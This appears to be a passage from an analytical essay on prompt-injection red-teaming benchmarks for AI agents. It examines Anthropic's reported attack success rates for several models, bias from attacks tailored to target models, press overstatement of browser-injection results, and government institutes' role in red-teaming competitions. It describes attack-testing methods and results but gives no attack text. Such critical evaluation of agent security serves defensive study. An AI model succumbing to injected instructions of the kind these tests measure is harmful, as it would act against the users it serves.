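Anthropic marked the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable, because players had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. In September it left out every model that had been a target. This makes the comparison fairer, because players tailor attacks to the model they are targeting, but some bias may remain. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so a new model may still be at a disadvantage if players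 attacked its predecessor heavily.

The September benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than double the July figure, although the test now also included handovers to an older model. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, 1.0%, and the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had 9.2%. Anthropic wrote that all Claude models were "substantially more robust than other frontier models". The data support this for recorded attacks in these scenarios. Anthropic also warns in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and the results with the stronger version of Shade are a good reason to take it seriously.

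The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 is worded more carefully. In its summary, Anthropic claims only the best result yet seen on a particular test, an external benchmark by Gray Swan.

Other developers have published less data to compare. VentureBeat looked at three companies' disclosures and found that only one had reported how success rates rise with the number of attempts. A company that publishes such figures gives critics more to question than one that publishes none, so problems in Anthropic's cards are not evidence that its practice is worse.

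Press coverage can go well beyond the original claim. The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on 129 browser scenarios in which no attack succeeded. Opus 5 had its strongest safeguards on in that test. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with reasoning on and in 15 with it off. The limit by scenario is 2.3%, so even the protected system could fail in up to about one in 43 similar scenarios.

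Government institutes have helped run the contests and used the results. In 2025, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, coordinated the judging. In the later contest, UK AISI and CAISI commented on the scoring and scenarios and received the full data, which CAISI plans to use to improve its security tests.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. It also makes the stronger claim that competitions and comparative testing "can help inform users of the risk profiles of different models". This is reasonable for differences as large as the one between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company choosing between two models with attack success rates of 1.0% and 1.3% would learn little from the ranking, and would do better to test both with its own tools,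 data and filters.
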